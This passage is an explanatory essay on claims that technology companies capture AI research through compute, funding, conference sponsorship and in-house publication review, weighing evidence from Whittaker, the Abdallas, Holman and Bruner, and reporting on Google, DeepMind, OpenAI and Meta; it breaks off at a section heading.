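# Industry Capture of AI Research and AI Safety: The Critique and the Evidence

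## What capture means and why computing power matters

Industry capture of AI research is the claim that a few technology companies shape what scholars study about artificial intelligence, and so what everyone else can learn about it. These companies own much of the computing power and data that modern AI needs, pay for much of the research and employ many of the people who do it. The best-known version of the claim comes from Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google, co-founded the AI Now Institute and later became president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the messaging app. Her paper *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argued that reliance on AI that needs so much data and computing power gives a few firms influence over both the direction of the technology and the universities that want to study it. In the same year, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the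 companies' role in academia with that of the tobacco industry. Some technical researchers have since taken up the argument. In *Irresponsible AI*, Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova et al. (2025), from the Montreal AI institute Mila, complain that their own colleagues often overlook company influence, probably because it is everywhere.

Computing power, or compute, means the chips and running time needed to train, run and study an AI model. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and who holds power over the people affected. AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research, which tries to make a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Whittaker wrote mostly about AI ethics and machine learning in general, but the argument is not limited to those fields.

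### Capture and its neighbours

Capture happens when a field meant to study or check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests, whether or not anyone intends it. Political scientists and economists already used the phrase "regulatory capture" for a government agency that ends up working for the companies it oversees. Investigators can compare an agency's rulings and licences with what the public interest required. A research field has no such record, so the evidence has to come from what its members study and publish, and from what they leave alone, which is hard to count.

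Capture is different from a conflict of interest or bias in an individual researcher. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. A professor with a Google grant has one from the day the money arrives, even if every later paper is scrupulous. Bias is an actual slant in the work, and it can arise without company money, so someone who has believed in neural networks since graduate school may be biased in their favour. A field full of conflicts of interest may still do its job if the money comes from rivals or researchers don't let it influence them. Capture can also happen with hardly any bias in individual papers. If companies lent chips only to researchers whose honest questions suited them, each paper would be sound, but researchers as a group would have stopped asking certain questions.

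A company co-opts a criticism when it adopts a weakened version of it and continues the practice that was criticized. Whittaker's essay gives the example of "AI bias bounties", which are rewards for finding discriminatory errors in a system. Whittaker argues that these schemes treat discrimination as bad code and make engineers the judges of it.

In the same passage, Whittaker makes the essay's sharpest charge, that firms fund and elevate their "weakest critics". She means institutions and coalitions, often in AI ethics, that discuss company power as an abstract question of governance and take the industry's present shape for granted. This is plausible as a description of incentives, but testing it requires judging how weak a critic is without looking at who funded them, because the charge can't be disproved if company money itself counts as the sign of weakness.

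### Whittaker's argument

The essay is short and moves quickly between history, polemic and example. The argument underneath has four premises:

1. The celebrated advances of the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and compute, and owed little to new techniques.
2. A few large companies hold both.
3. Academics who want to do leading work must get access to these resources on the companies' terms.
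4. People who depend on a company tend to avoid work that threatens it, and the company can punish those who don't.

If all four hold, capture follows without any conspiracy.

Whittaker's history starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that won a 2012 contest by a wide margin. On this reading, AlexNet showed that decades-old algorithms could produce startling results with enough labelled images and fast enough chips, both of which large internet companies had in abundance. These companies then formed closer ties with universities. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a trade-press summary of the essay, lists company-sponsored PhD programmes, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

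Whittaker supports the claim about punishment with the example of the Cold War, when the US military funded a large part of American science and, on Whittaker's account, used that position to shape what academics studied and to punish dissent. The essay's references include a 1992 newspaper report that the Army had accused a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era missile-defence programme, of falsifying credentials. The parallel is limited because the military could classify research and revoke security clearances, whereas technology companies compete with one another, and a researcher who falls out with Google can try Microsoft or a foundation. But in both cases, researchers have reason to be careful when there are few other places to go.

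### Old algorithms and new machines

AlexNet fits poorly with the view that resources mattered and ideas did not. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto on two consumer graphics cards, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that academics had assembled. So in 2012 a university lab could get the resources it needed for a breakthrough. At the start of the boom, concentration in industry came after that breakthrough. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2013 Hinton sold Google a startup built out of the lab and moved there with both students.

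Techniques also advanced. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new idea from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, and its great strength was that it made good use of very many chips. Whittaker made a more careful version of the argument in the speech excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), granting that new architectures had emerged but saying that data and compute still "determine who 'wins' and who loses". This claim about competition is much easier to defend than the claim that there were no breakthroughs.

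Better technique can also partly make up for smaller scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Olmo has about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and xAI's Grok 4 has nearly ninety times as many. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks and attributes Olmo's performance to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. "Comparable" is generous, since the survey's chart for one such benchmark, a high-school mathematics exam, shows the slightly earlier Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%.

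A blog post that borrows Whittaker's title, *The steep cost of capture* (2025), raises a different objection. It cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, over the decades, methods that exploit more computation have outperformed methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. If Sutton is right, spending on chips was a sound scientific bet, and the companies did more than rebrand old algorithms.

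This changes who deserves the credit, but researchers still depend on computing power. If anything, they depend on it more, because the better scale works, the more a researcher without chips is missing. Whittaker overstated the case against new techniques, but the argument depends only on compute being necessary for leading work, and the history of the transformer is good evidence that it is.

### Who holds the compute

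The figures mostly support Whittaker on concentration. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, on criteria such as technical advance, historical importance and citations, so the list doesn't include every model and may favour organisations that can afford the largest systems. Budgets also point to concentration, however. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

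The companies at the top of the list fit the argument less well. Whittaker had in mind established giants whose business had given them both computing power and data. OpenAI and Anthropic began without large stores of user data, and according to the 2025 blog post, their success proves that a frontier model does not require them. Tan and Thelen, writing about the cloud business, also rank data below compute, which they call the "crucial competitive resource".

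Critics reply that the newcomers rent their computing power from the largest tech companies. The AI Now Institute describes AI developers as "propped up by Big Tech firms". An article quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* goes further, saying there is "no AI without Big Tech", since nearly every startup and research lab trains its systems on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The premise therefore still holds for computing power, which is scarce, but data matters less than Whittaker supposed. Researchers are better off with more companies to ask for access, but the blogger accepts that they depend on industry's goodwill as much as before.

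Open-weight models are a more serious complication for the view that concentration matters. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify it. Stanford HAI found that open weights without restrictions on use were the second most common form of release among the notable models of 2025.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, had already argued against that conclusion. They accept that openness can allow transparency, reuse, and some kinds of oversight and experimentation. But they find that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often use talk of openness in ways that make it worse.

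Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different activities. Open weights do little to change who can build the next model, but they greatly help university groups study the inner workings of existing models. Those groups can still study only what developers choose to publish.

### Research that needs a company and research that doesn't

AI researchers were moving into industry before chatbots appeared. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented the shift in *Science* in 2023. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite their findings that 21% of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities went to industry in 2004 and 70% in 2020, and that the number of professors leaving for companies had grown eightfold since 2006. The latest count, in the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, puts industry's share of new PhDs lower, at 62.75% in 2024, with 31.59% going to academia.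 Academia accounted for all of the growth in numbers since 2022.

Akcigit and colleagues linked the publication records of 42,000 established researchers to US Census employment data. Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% by 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including some non-profit labs. Pay explains part of the movement. Between 2001 and 2021, after inflation, earnings at the top 1% level rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. Compute explains another part. The Berkeley professor Anca Dragan said she joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needs data, compute and a budget, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026).

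Yet in the same Census-linked data, industry wrote only 32% of AI papers, up from 27% two decades earlier. Universities still produce most of the published research. Part of the gap arises because researchers who move to industry for good publish, on average, 65% fewer papers a year. They also collect more than six times as many patents. The data do not show whether employers hold papers back or the researchers lose interest in writing them. Either way, less of their work becomes public, without anyone having to pressure a critic.

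Academics need the companies for some research but not for much of the rest. Universities have largely stopped building the biggest systems. By 爱范儿's figures, academic labs independently developed about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and under 10% in the 2020s. One exception is Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model that a Stanford doctoral student developed under the supervision of Sanmi Koyejo. Koyejo left for Meta in July 2026, one of several departures 张 describes in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Proving theorems about learning, tracing where a dataset's pictures came from, or writing a history of military funding or an essay like Whittaker's takes little compute or none. Alignment research falls in between, since some experiments run on small models and others concern behaviour that appears only in the largest ones.

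Even inexpensive research can require a developer's permission. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and offered 45 of them through an API, which lets outsiders send queries to the developer's servers. Auditors can do a lot with queries at little cost, but the developer sets the terms. Without the training code, outsiders also cannot reproduce the developer's results or check many of the safety claims that come with them.

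Dependence may also show in what researchers choose to work on. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that find a "narrowing of AI research", in which teams, especially those with industry members, concentrate on a limited number of tasks and methods. This is close to a measure of agenda-setting, which is influence over which questions get studied rather than over the answers, but it is imperfect because researchers also concentrate on a method when it works.

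### Changing the patron

The claim that dependent people keep quiet is the hardest of the four to test, because there is no record of projects that nobody dared to start. Critics can cite Google's dismissal of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, but defenders can answer that the critics still publish their work. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, for example, presented their attack on big tech at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that the same companies sponsor. By their count, seven of the conference's twelve board members have corporate affiliations. One workshop paper is weak evidence about people who decided against writing one, but it does suggest that depending on these companies is far from being controlled by them.

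Whittaker's Cold War history is the best argument against expecting too much of public money as a remedy for industry capture. If the military distorted science then, state funding does not in itself free researchers, but changes which findings are risky for them. A scholar on a government grant can criticise Amazon at little risk but may hesitate to criticise a weapons programme. The Nation says that when universities and government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, paid for most AI research, scientific inquiry drove the researchers, while "Cold War imperatives were always a significant factor". Public and corporate funders can also work together, as the National Science Foundation and Amazon did on fairness research.

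Having another funder to turn to seems to protect critics. After her time at Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from five foundations and, as Biometric Update reports, plans to seek other philanthropic support if the institute's research antagonises one of them. The institute is independent, but its funding is tiny compared with Google's spending on DeepMind, which was about four hundred times as much in 2021.

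For compute, the main public remedy in the United States has been a shared national facility. Stanford HAI called for a National Research Cloud that would give academics affordable access to high-end machines and government datasets, and the idea grew into the National AI Research Resource. Whittaker objected that the government would license the machines from the same companies whose power the project was meant to reduce. Without fundamental changes, Whittaker told FedScoop, the scheme amounted to "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". ITPro Today reports that large technology firms have contributed computing resources, including one donation worth $20 million. In social-media posts, Whittaker also argued that anyone who accepts such access as vital already believes the industry's marketing, and that the billions could be spent elsewhere.

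A cluster that the government owned and ran would address the objection about subsidy. If the government rented machines instead, a public panel rather than a company would still decide who gets time and for what project, which ought to reassure anyone who fears retaliation. Neither arrangement would address the complaint about marketing, because researchers would presumably use the machines to build and study the same kind of AI.

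## Company money in universities and the comparison with tobacco

Besides giving universities access to chips, companies pay for grants, prizes and PhD fellowships, and sponsor the conferences where academics present their work. Whittaker's argument about dependence also covers this money, which is easier to count than projects that academics were afraid to start. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) counted such funding among computer scientists at four leading universities and compared it with the tobacco industry's funding of health research.

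### The tobacco playbook

Cigarette makers launched their research programme in 1954, two years after Reader's Digest reported the link between smoking and lung cancer. By 1986 their Council for Tobacco Research was boasting of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Internal documents that emerged in lawsuits showed that the industry had planned this. Abdalla and Abdalla take four goals for such funding from the literature on tobacco and look for a parallel to each among technology companies.

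| Goal | Tobacco | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Jurors in a 1990 Mississippi trial saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council supported | Google publicised how many papers it had released on responsible AI |
| Influence universities' events and decisions | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor | Google sponsored and planned a conference to shift the debate on antitrust law, and invited a token critic |
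| Influence research questions | The council refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking is dangerous | Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" |
| Find receptive academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke | A former Google policy employee described using a professor to influence policy |

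The parallel on research questions is weak because the tobacco council chose among outside applicants, while Google instructed its own staff. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that company grants to academics may go through similar public-relations checks, but they give no example.

The brothers argue that industry money distorts research whatever the donor intends. They do not allege that technology companies set out to influence academia. They point out that the tobacco companies' intentions came to light only through litigation, and that they themselves had no comparable files on Google or Facebook. Mohamed Abdalla attributed the companies' behaviour to the profit motive in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (*Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, 2020), and said they were not "evil per se".

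The brothers had two reasons for choosing such a charged comparison. One is that historians have studied tobacco so thoroughly that investigators can learn from its history what to look for. The other is openly rhetorical. Academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research, and they engaged more critically once the brothers brought up tobacco. The tactic also put some people off. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Disgust at tobacco money is useful for getting readers' attention, but it is not evidence that technology money works the same way.

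### Counting the ties

Abdalla and Abdalla collected data on all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They counted anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI since 2015 as AI ethics faculty, so the group includes people who mostly work on something else.

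Of the 33 ethics professors with known funding sources, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from one of these companies. If PhD fellowships, internships, consulting and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 (97%) had some financial tie.

Another 16 ethics professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The funded share would be 39% (19 of 49) if none of them had taken company money and 71% (35 of 49) if all of them had. The same calculation puts the share with any tie between 65% and 98%. Both lower bounds are substantial, though a summer internship twenty years ago counts as much towards the second range as a large current grant.

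The companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. Among all AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among ethicists. Among all computer scientists, the share was 52%. This is consistent with companies funding AI research in general, for their own technical reasons. But the figures will disappoint anyone who hoped that people who study the industry's harms would keep more distance from it than other computer scientists do.

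The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI and society published after 2015. They found 17 position papers by academics or industry researchers, and 10 of them had at least one author with a past or present tie. That is a small sample from two general science journals, but a later study of AI conferences describes the result as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals".

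None of these figures measures whether company ties changed the research. The 14 ethics professors without company grants were an obvious comparison group, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not check whether those professors' papers addressed different questions or reached harsher conclusions. Researchers with company ties can also be harsh critics. Mohamed Abdalla himself had interned at Google, which the study's broader measure would count as a tie.

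### How money can shift a field of honest researchers

Company money can change what a field concludes without changing any professor's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show how, starting with a disaster in heart medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A Harvard group under Bernard Lown wanted to see whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others checked whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

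Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth, whose views predated the funding. With the money, these researchers published prolifically, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Eventually their measure became the default even for scientists without industry funding. When one of the funded researchers, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, about two and a half times as likely according to Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias*.

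Holman and Bruner call it industrial selection when a company shifts a field's results by funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour the company. Suppose that 100 researchers study whether a product is harmful, and each completes one study a year. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. Each year, 30 + 10 = 40 of the 100 studies find harm. If company funding then doubles the second group's output, and no researcher changes their mind or their method, 30 + 20 = 50 of 150 studies find harm, or 33%.

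The effect can grow if students learn their method from whoever publishes most. Two thirds of the next generation will then use the second method, and with the company still doubling that group's output, findings of harm fall to 28%. If the company then withdraws, the figure recovers only to 33%, because most researchers now use the second method. Whether this is a distortion depends on which method is better. If the second had been more accurate, the company would have brought the field closer to the truth, although for its own reasons.

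Holman and Bruner's simulation works on the same principle. Twenty simulated scientists choose between two treatments, run trials of the one they think better, and share the results. Their methods differ, so some honestly measure the worse treatment as the better one. Newcomers copy the methods of productive colleagues. When a company funds extra trials by scientists whose methods favor its drug, the community settles on the better treatment less often, even though every member reasons correctly from the data and ignores who is paying. If everyone uses the same method, the company's money doesn't have this effect because there are no differences in method for it to exploit.

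In the simulation, adding a public funder that rewards the most productive scientists makes the bias worse, because company money has already made the scientists it supports more productive. Public money helps only if the funder ignores company-backed work when judging applicants. These results show that selection alone can bias a field of honest scientists, but not that it has biased any particular field.

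Companies can also fund sound research on other causes of the harm they are blamed for. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) discusses Coca-Cola, which paid for research on exercise and obesity. Exercise does matter for health, and the research could be excellent. But when people who know that obesity is rising learn that inactivity explains much of the rise, they have reason to blame sugary drinks less. The paper compares this to someone who sneezes and suspects a cold, then suspects it less after hearing that the pollen count is high. A perfectly rational person would reason the same way, so better reasoning doesn't protect people who hear about only one cause.

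The influence of rival industries on research may partly cancel out. Sugar companies funded research on dietary fat and heart disease while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar.

### Looking for the effect in technology research

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that social media companies use both techniques and have steered research on misinformation and polarisation towards what users do and away from how the platforms work. Facebook, for instance, produced a study attributing polarisation more to users than to its algorithm, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels that discourage people from sharing falsehoods.

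One of the critics' examples concerns how Meta judged results. Meta researchers looking for benefits to well-being accepted a finding if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. Meta's collaborations with outside academics on the 2020 US election used stricter rules. In one of those studies, people who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers therefore did not count the result as significant, though it would have passed the well-being test. The stricter rule is good practice, and critics picked out this pair of studies, so the example is telling but does not show how common such differences are.

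The same group tried to measure influence systematically in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). They collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They then looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

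They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers showed any link to industry in print. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The most common tie was past collaboration, and a reader may reasonably worry less about a co-authored paper than about a grant. But public records miss a great deal. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding listed there appeared in public records.

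Company ties were concentrated in a few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all years of company support and collaboration. But they were prominent, and prominent people decide what others can publish. Editors with company ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of those papers disclosed the editors' ties.

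The study comes closest to showing that industry ties change research in its findings about topics. Papers with ties were unusually common in the cluster on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in the cluster on platform dynamics, where one would expect to find research on harms caused by the platforms' design. This pattern is consistent with industrial distraction. In the other three clusters, which included mental health, ties were about as common as in the papers overall. That counts against the idea that company money avoids every awkward subject, since harm to teenagers' mental health is one of the most damaging accusations these companies face. The study did not compare what tied and independent researchers concluded within a topic.

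It also can't show what caused the pattern. Companies may have changed researchers' priorities, or chosen researchers whose priorities already suited them, as Holman and Bruner's model predicts. Or researchers may have approached the companies because experiments on sharing required the companies' help, while researchers studying networks could use public data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave the first two possibilities open, and they also don't know whether ties to companies make scientists prominent or prominent scientists attract those ties.

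*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is the largest count for AI itself. It covers the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. Despite the title, it counts any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9%. Between 2018 and 2022 it averaged 10%, compared with 51% for public and non-profit funders. The 10% is not directly comparable with the Abdallas' 58%, because they counted anyone who had ever received an award, whereas an acknowledgement concerns a single paper.

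Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those that named no funder. The paper also reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly funded ones, but this is misleading because the threshold for "highly cited" was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. The claim that company-funded research is insular is also weak. Company-funded papers disproportionately cite one another, but papers in each of the other two groups do this even more.

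Citations measure attention, which matters if company-backed methods spread by imitation. But they can't separate the effect of money from that of better equipment, famous authors, or software that everyone has to cite. To show that funding changes AI research, someone would have to follow the same researchers before and after a grant, or compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

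Medicine has better evidence that company funding affects results, because researchers run hundreds of trials on the same question about a drug, and reviewers can compare the results by sponsor. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite a long series of such reviews in which company-sponsored trials more often favoured the sponsor.

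### Conferences and their sponsors

In computer science, conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields, so sponsoring one raises the same worry as a grant. Abdalla and Abdalla found that at least two of the 14 companies they studied were top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS every year from 2015. All but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent post at one of these companies. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

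Sponsors also have a more ordinary motive, which is to recruit. NeurIPS describes itself to exhibitors as an "extraordinary recruiting opportunity". The top level of the NeurIPS (2025) sponsor list included Amazon and the Chinese payments company Ant Group, but also the trading firms Citadel, Jump Trading and Optiver, which greatly need mathematicians and have little stake in what anyone concludes about AI ethics.

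FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is the harder case because it studies its sponsors' own conduct. Google sponsored the conference in each of its first three years. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors pay between $10,000 and $75,000 into a common fund and have no say over papers, speakers or committees. These are real safeguards that not every conference has. When FAccT (2023) reviewed other conferences' sponsorship rules, it could find no policy at several comparable events, including the International Conference on Machine Learning.

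But a sponsorship policy does not cover the funding of individual papers. Young and colleagues describe a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software from the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics paid the university team and set the scope of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit found that the software met a US legal guideline on discrimination, under which no group's selection rate should fall below four fifths of the highest group's. Pymetrics then advertised the product as "independently audited".

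The published paper disclosed all of this and stated that the company had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that a more independent team might have reached the same result. They object that the company ruled out some questions in advance, and that the paper would probably never have appeared if the result had been bad. Reviewers did not see the authors' names, so they may not have known who paid. To its credit, FAccT published this criticism of itself the following year.

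### Objections

Academics who read drafts of the Abdallas' paper often replied that peer review was protection enough. The Abdallas answer that medicine and public health also have peer review, and nobody there regards it as a solution to conflicts of interest. In one example from Catalog of Bias, selective publication and changes to the analysis inflated the average effect in published drug studies by roughly 30% compared with the data submitted to the US regulator. Reviewers can judge only the paper in front of them and can't see which studies selection has left unfunded or unpublished.

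A better objection is that companies fund researchers who are already good. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry funding publish more and that the money lets them take up more novel topics. Company funding may well be a sign of talent, which would explain much of the gap in citations. But that does not rule out industrial selection, which can happen even when the researchers are good. Morganroth was a serious scientist, and drug companies had paid for some of the work that made him look like the best choice for the next grant.

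Finally, the technology and tobacco industries differ in three ways. The Abdallas concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to link a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. Both points make a ban harder to justify. Researchers also often need a platform owner's cooperation to study the platform, which gives technology companies a kind of leverage that tobacco companies never had, since nobody needs a cigarette company's permission to study lung cancer.

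The heart-drug case is a better comparison than tobacco. The drugs had sincere defenders and a plausible rationale, and the field went wrong without a cover-up. Google itself has treated funding as a reason to distrust research when it suited the company. It dismissed the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit critical of Google, on the grounds that Google's rival Oracle funded it.

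### Disclosure or sequestration

The usual remedy is to disclose financial ties. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher's funding history posted online, but they think disclosure reveals the problem without solving it. For research on technology's effects on society, they favour sequestration, which means cutting or severely limiting financial ties. They would move AI ethics out of computer science departments and keep it free of company money, while technical research could still take it.

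The record so far supports their doubts about disclosure, since most of the social media papers with industry ties did not disclose them. Better compliance would still leave some of the problem in place. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that even small favours make people with no dishonest intent feel a pull to reciprocate, and disclosure does not remove that pull. With industrial selection, individual researchers may have no bias of their own to disclose.

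Sequestration deals with both problems but has greater drawbacks. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that whoever acts first will probably suffer, because the money will go to someone else. Sequestration would also do nothing about access to data and models. Other fields have nonetheless begun to move toward it. According to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*, more than 800 academics have signed a letter asking universities to refuse fossil-fuel money for climate research, and Princeton voted to dissociate itself from 90 fossil-fuel companies.

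Some proposals would keep company money in universities but weaken a company's power to choose which researchers it funds, the step that industrial selection depends on. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes that companies fund organisations instead of named researchers, and that universities stop counting industry grants as a measure of performance. Abdalla has suggested that a central body manage company money for elite universities, much as pooled grant funds do.

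All of these proposals still need disclosure. A public funder that wants to discount company-backed work, as Holman and Bruner recommend, has to know which work companies backed. Young and colleagues therefore call for a shared registry of funding across computer science. It would record funding by lab and department, because many junior researchers do not know who is paying for their own work.

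## Safety research done inside AI companies

Researchers employed by an AI company know who funds their work, but an employer has more power over research than a donor does. It can choose the topics, withhold the results, and dismiss or reassign the researchers. Companies can have ordinary reasons for doing so, such as protecting trade secrets. Outsiders usually learn that a company has used these powers only when someone inside complains.

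### Choosing topics and approving papers

In 2020 Google introduced a review of "sensitive topics" that affected what its scientists studied and published. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, the company asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis, the oil industry or bias in Google's own services. This was in addition to the usual check for trade secrets.

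The same investigation found that a senior manager at Google told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services like YouTube. The manager added that they need not "hide from the real challenges". The draft had warned that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the researchers removed every reference to Google products. The paper was about aligning such systems with human values, so Google was editing alignment research. The two versions allow a before-and-after comparison that studies of company funding lack, but only for one paper.

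Google let another team publish its finding that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. But the team first cut its discussion of the legal risks, after more than 100 emails with company reviewers. Google declined to comment to Reuters. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that month that the company supported AI ethics scholarship and was working to improve its review process.

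Google DeepMind later adopted publication rules with a more openly commercial purpose. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites seven current and former DeepMind scientists who spoke to the Financial Times. According to ITdaily's summary, *Gemini Above All*, management held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made the company's Gemini models look bad. Management also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other AI systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Withholding these is strange from a safety perspective, because other developers and their users most need to know about such flaws. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research.

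OpenAI's economists study jobs rather than safety, but the company has the same powers over them as over its safety researchers. Tom Cunningham left the economics team in September 2025 and, in a farewell message, described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on an investigation by WIRED, adds that anonymous insiders thought the company had become more cautious about publishing on job losses. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, as "an actor in the world", had to take responsibility for outcomes.

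Kwon's answer concedes more than the spokesperson's, because a company that feels responsible for the effects of a finding has a reason to manage its release. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that the chief economist answers to the head of global affairs, a veteran of political damage control, which also suggests an interest in managing releases. Still, job losses are not a forbidden topic. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the subjects its economists study, though it does not explain who approves the results.

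Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a study in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook had presumably tried other remedies over the years, but the critics know of no company paper about a remedy that failed or backfired. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the published result is typical or the best of many.

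Leaks have exposed several studies that companies kept to themselves, but a company can also avoid creating the evidence, which leaves nothing to leak. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

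### Dismissing and reassigning researchers

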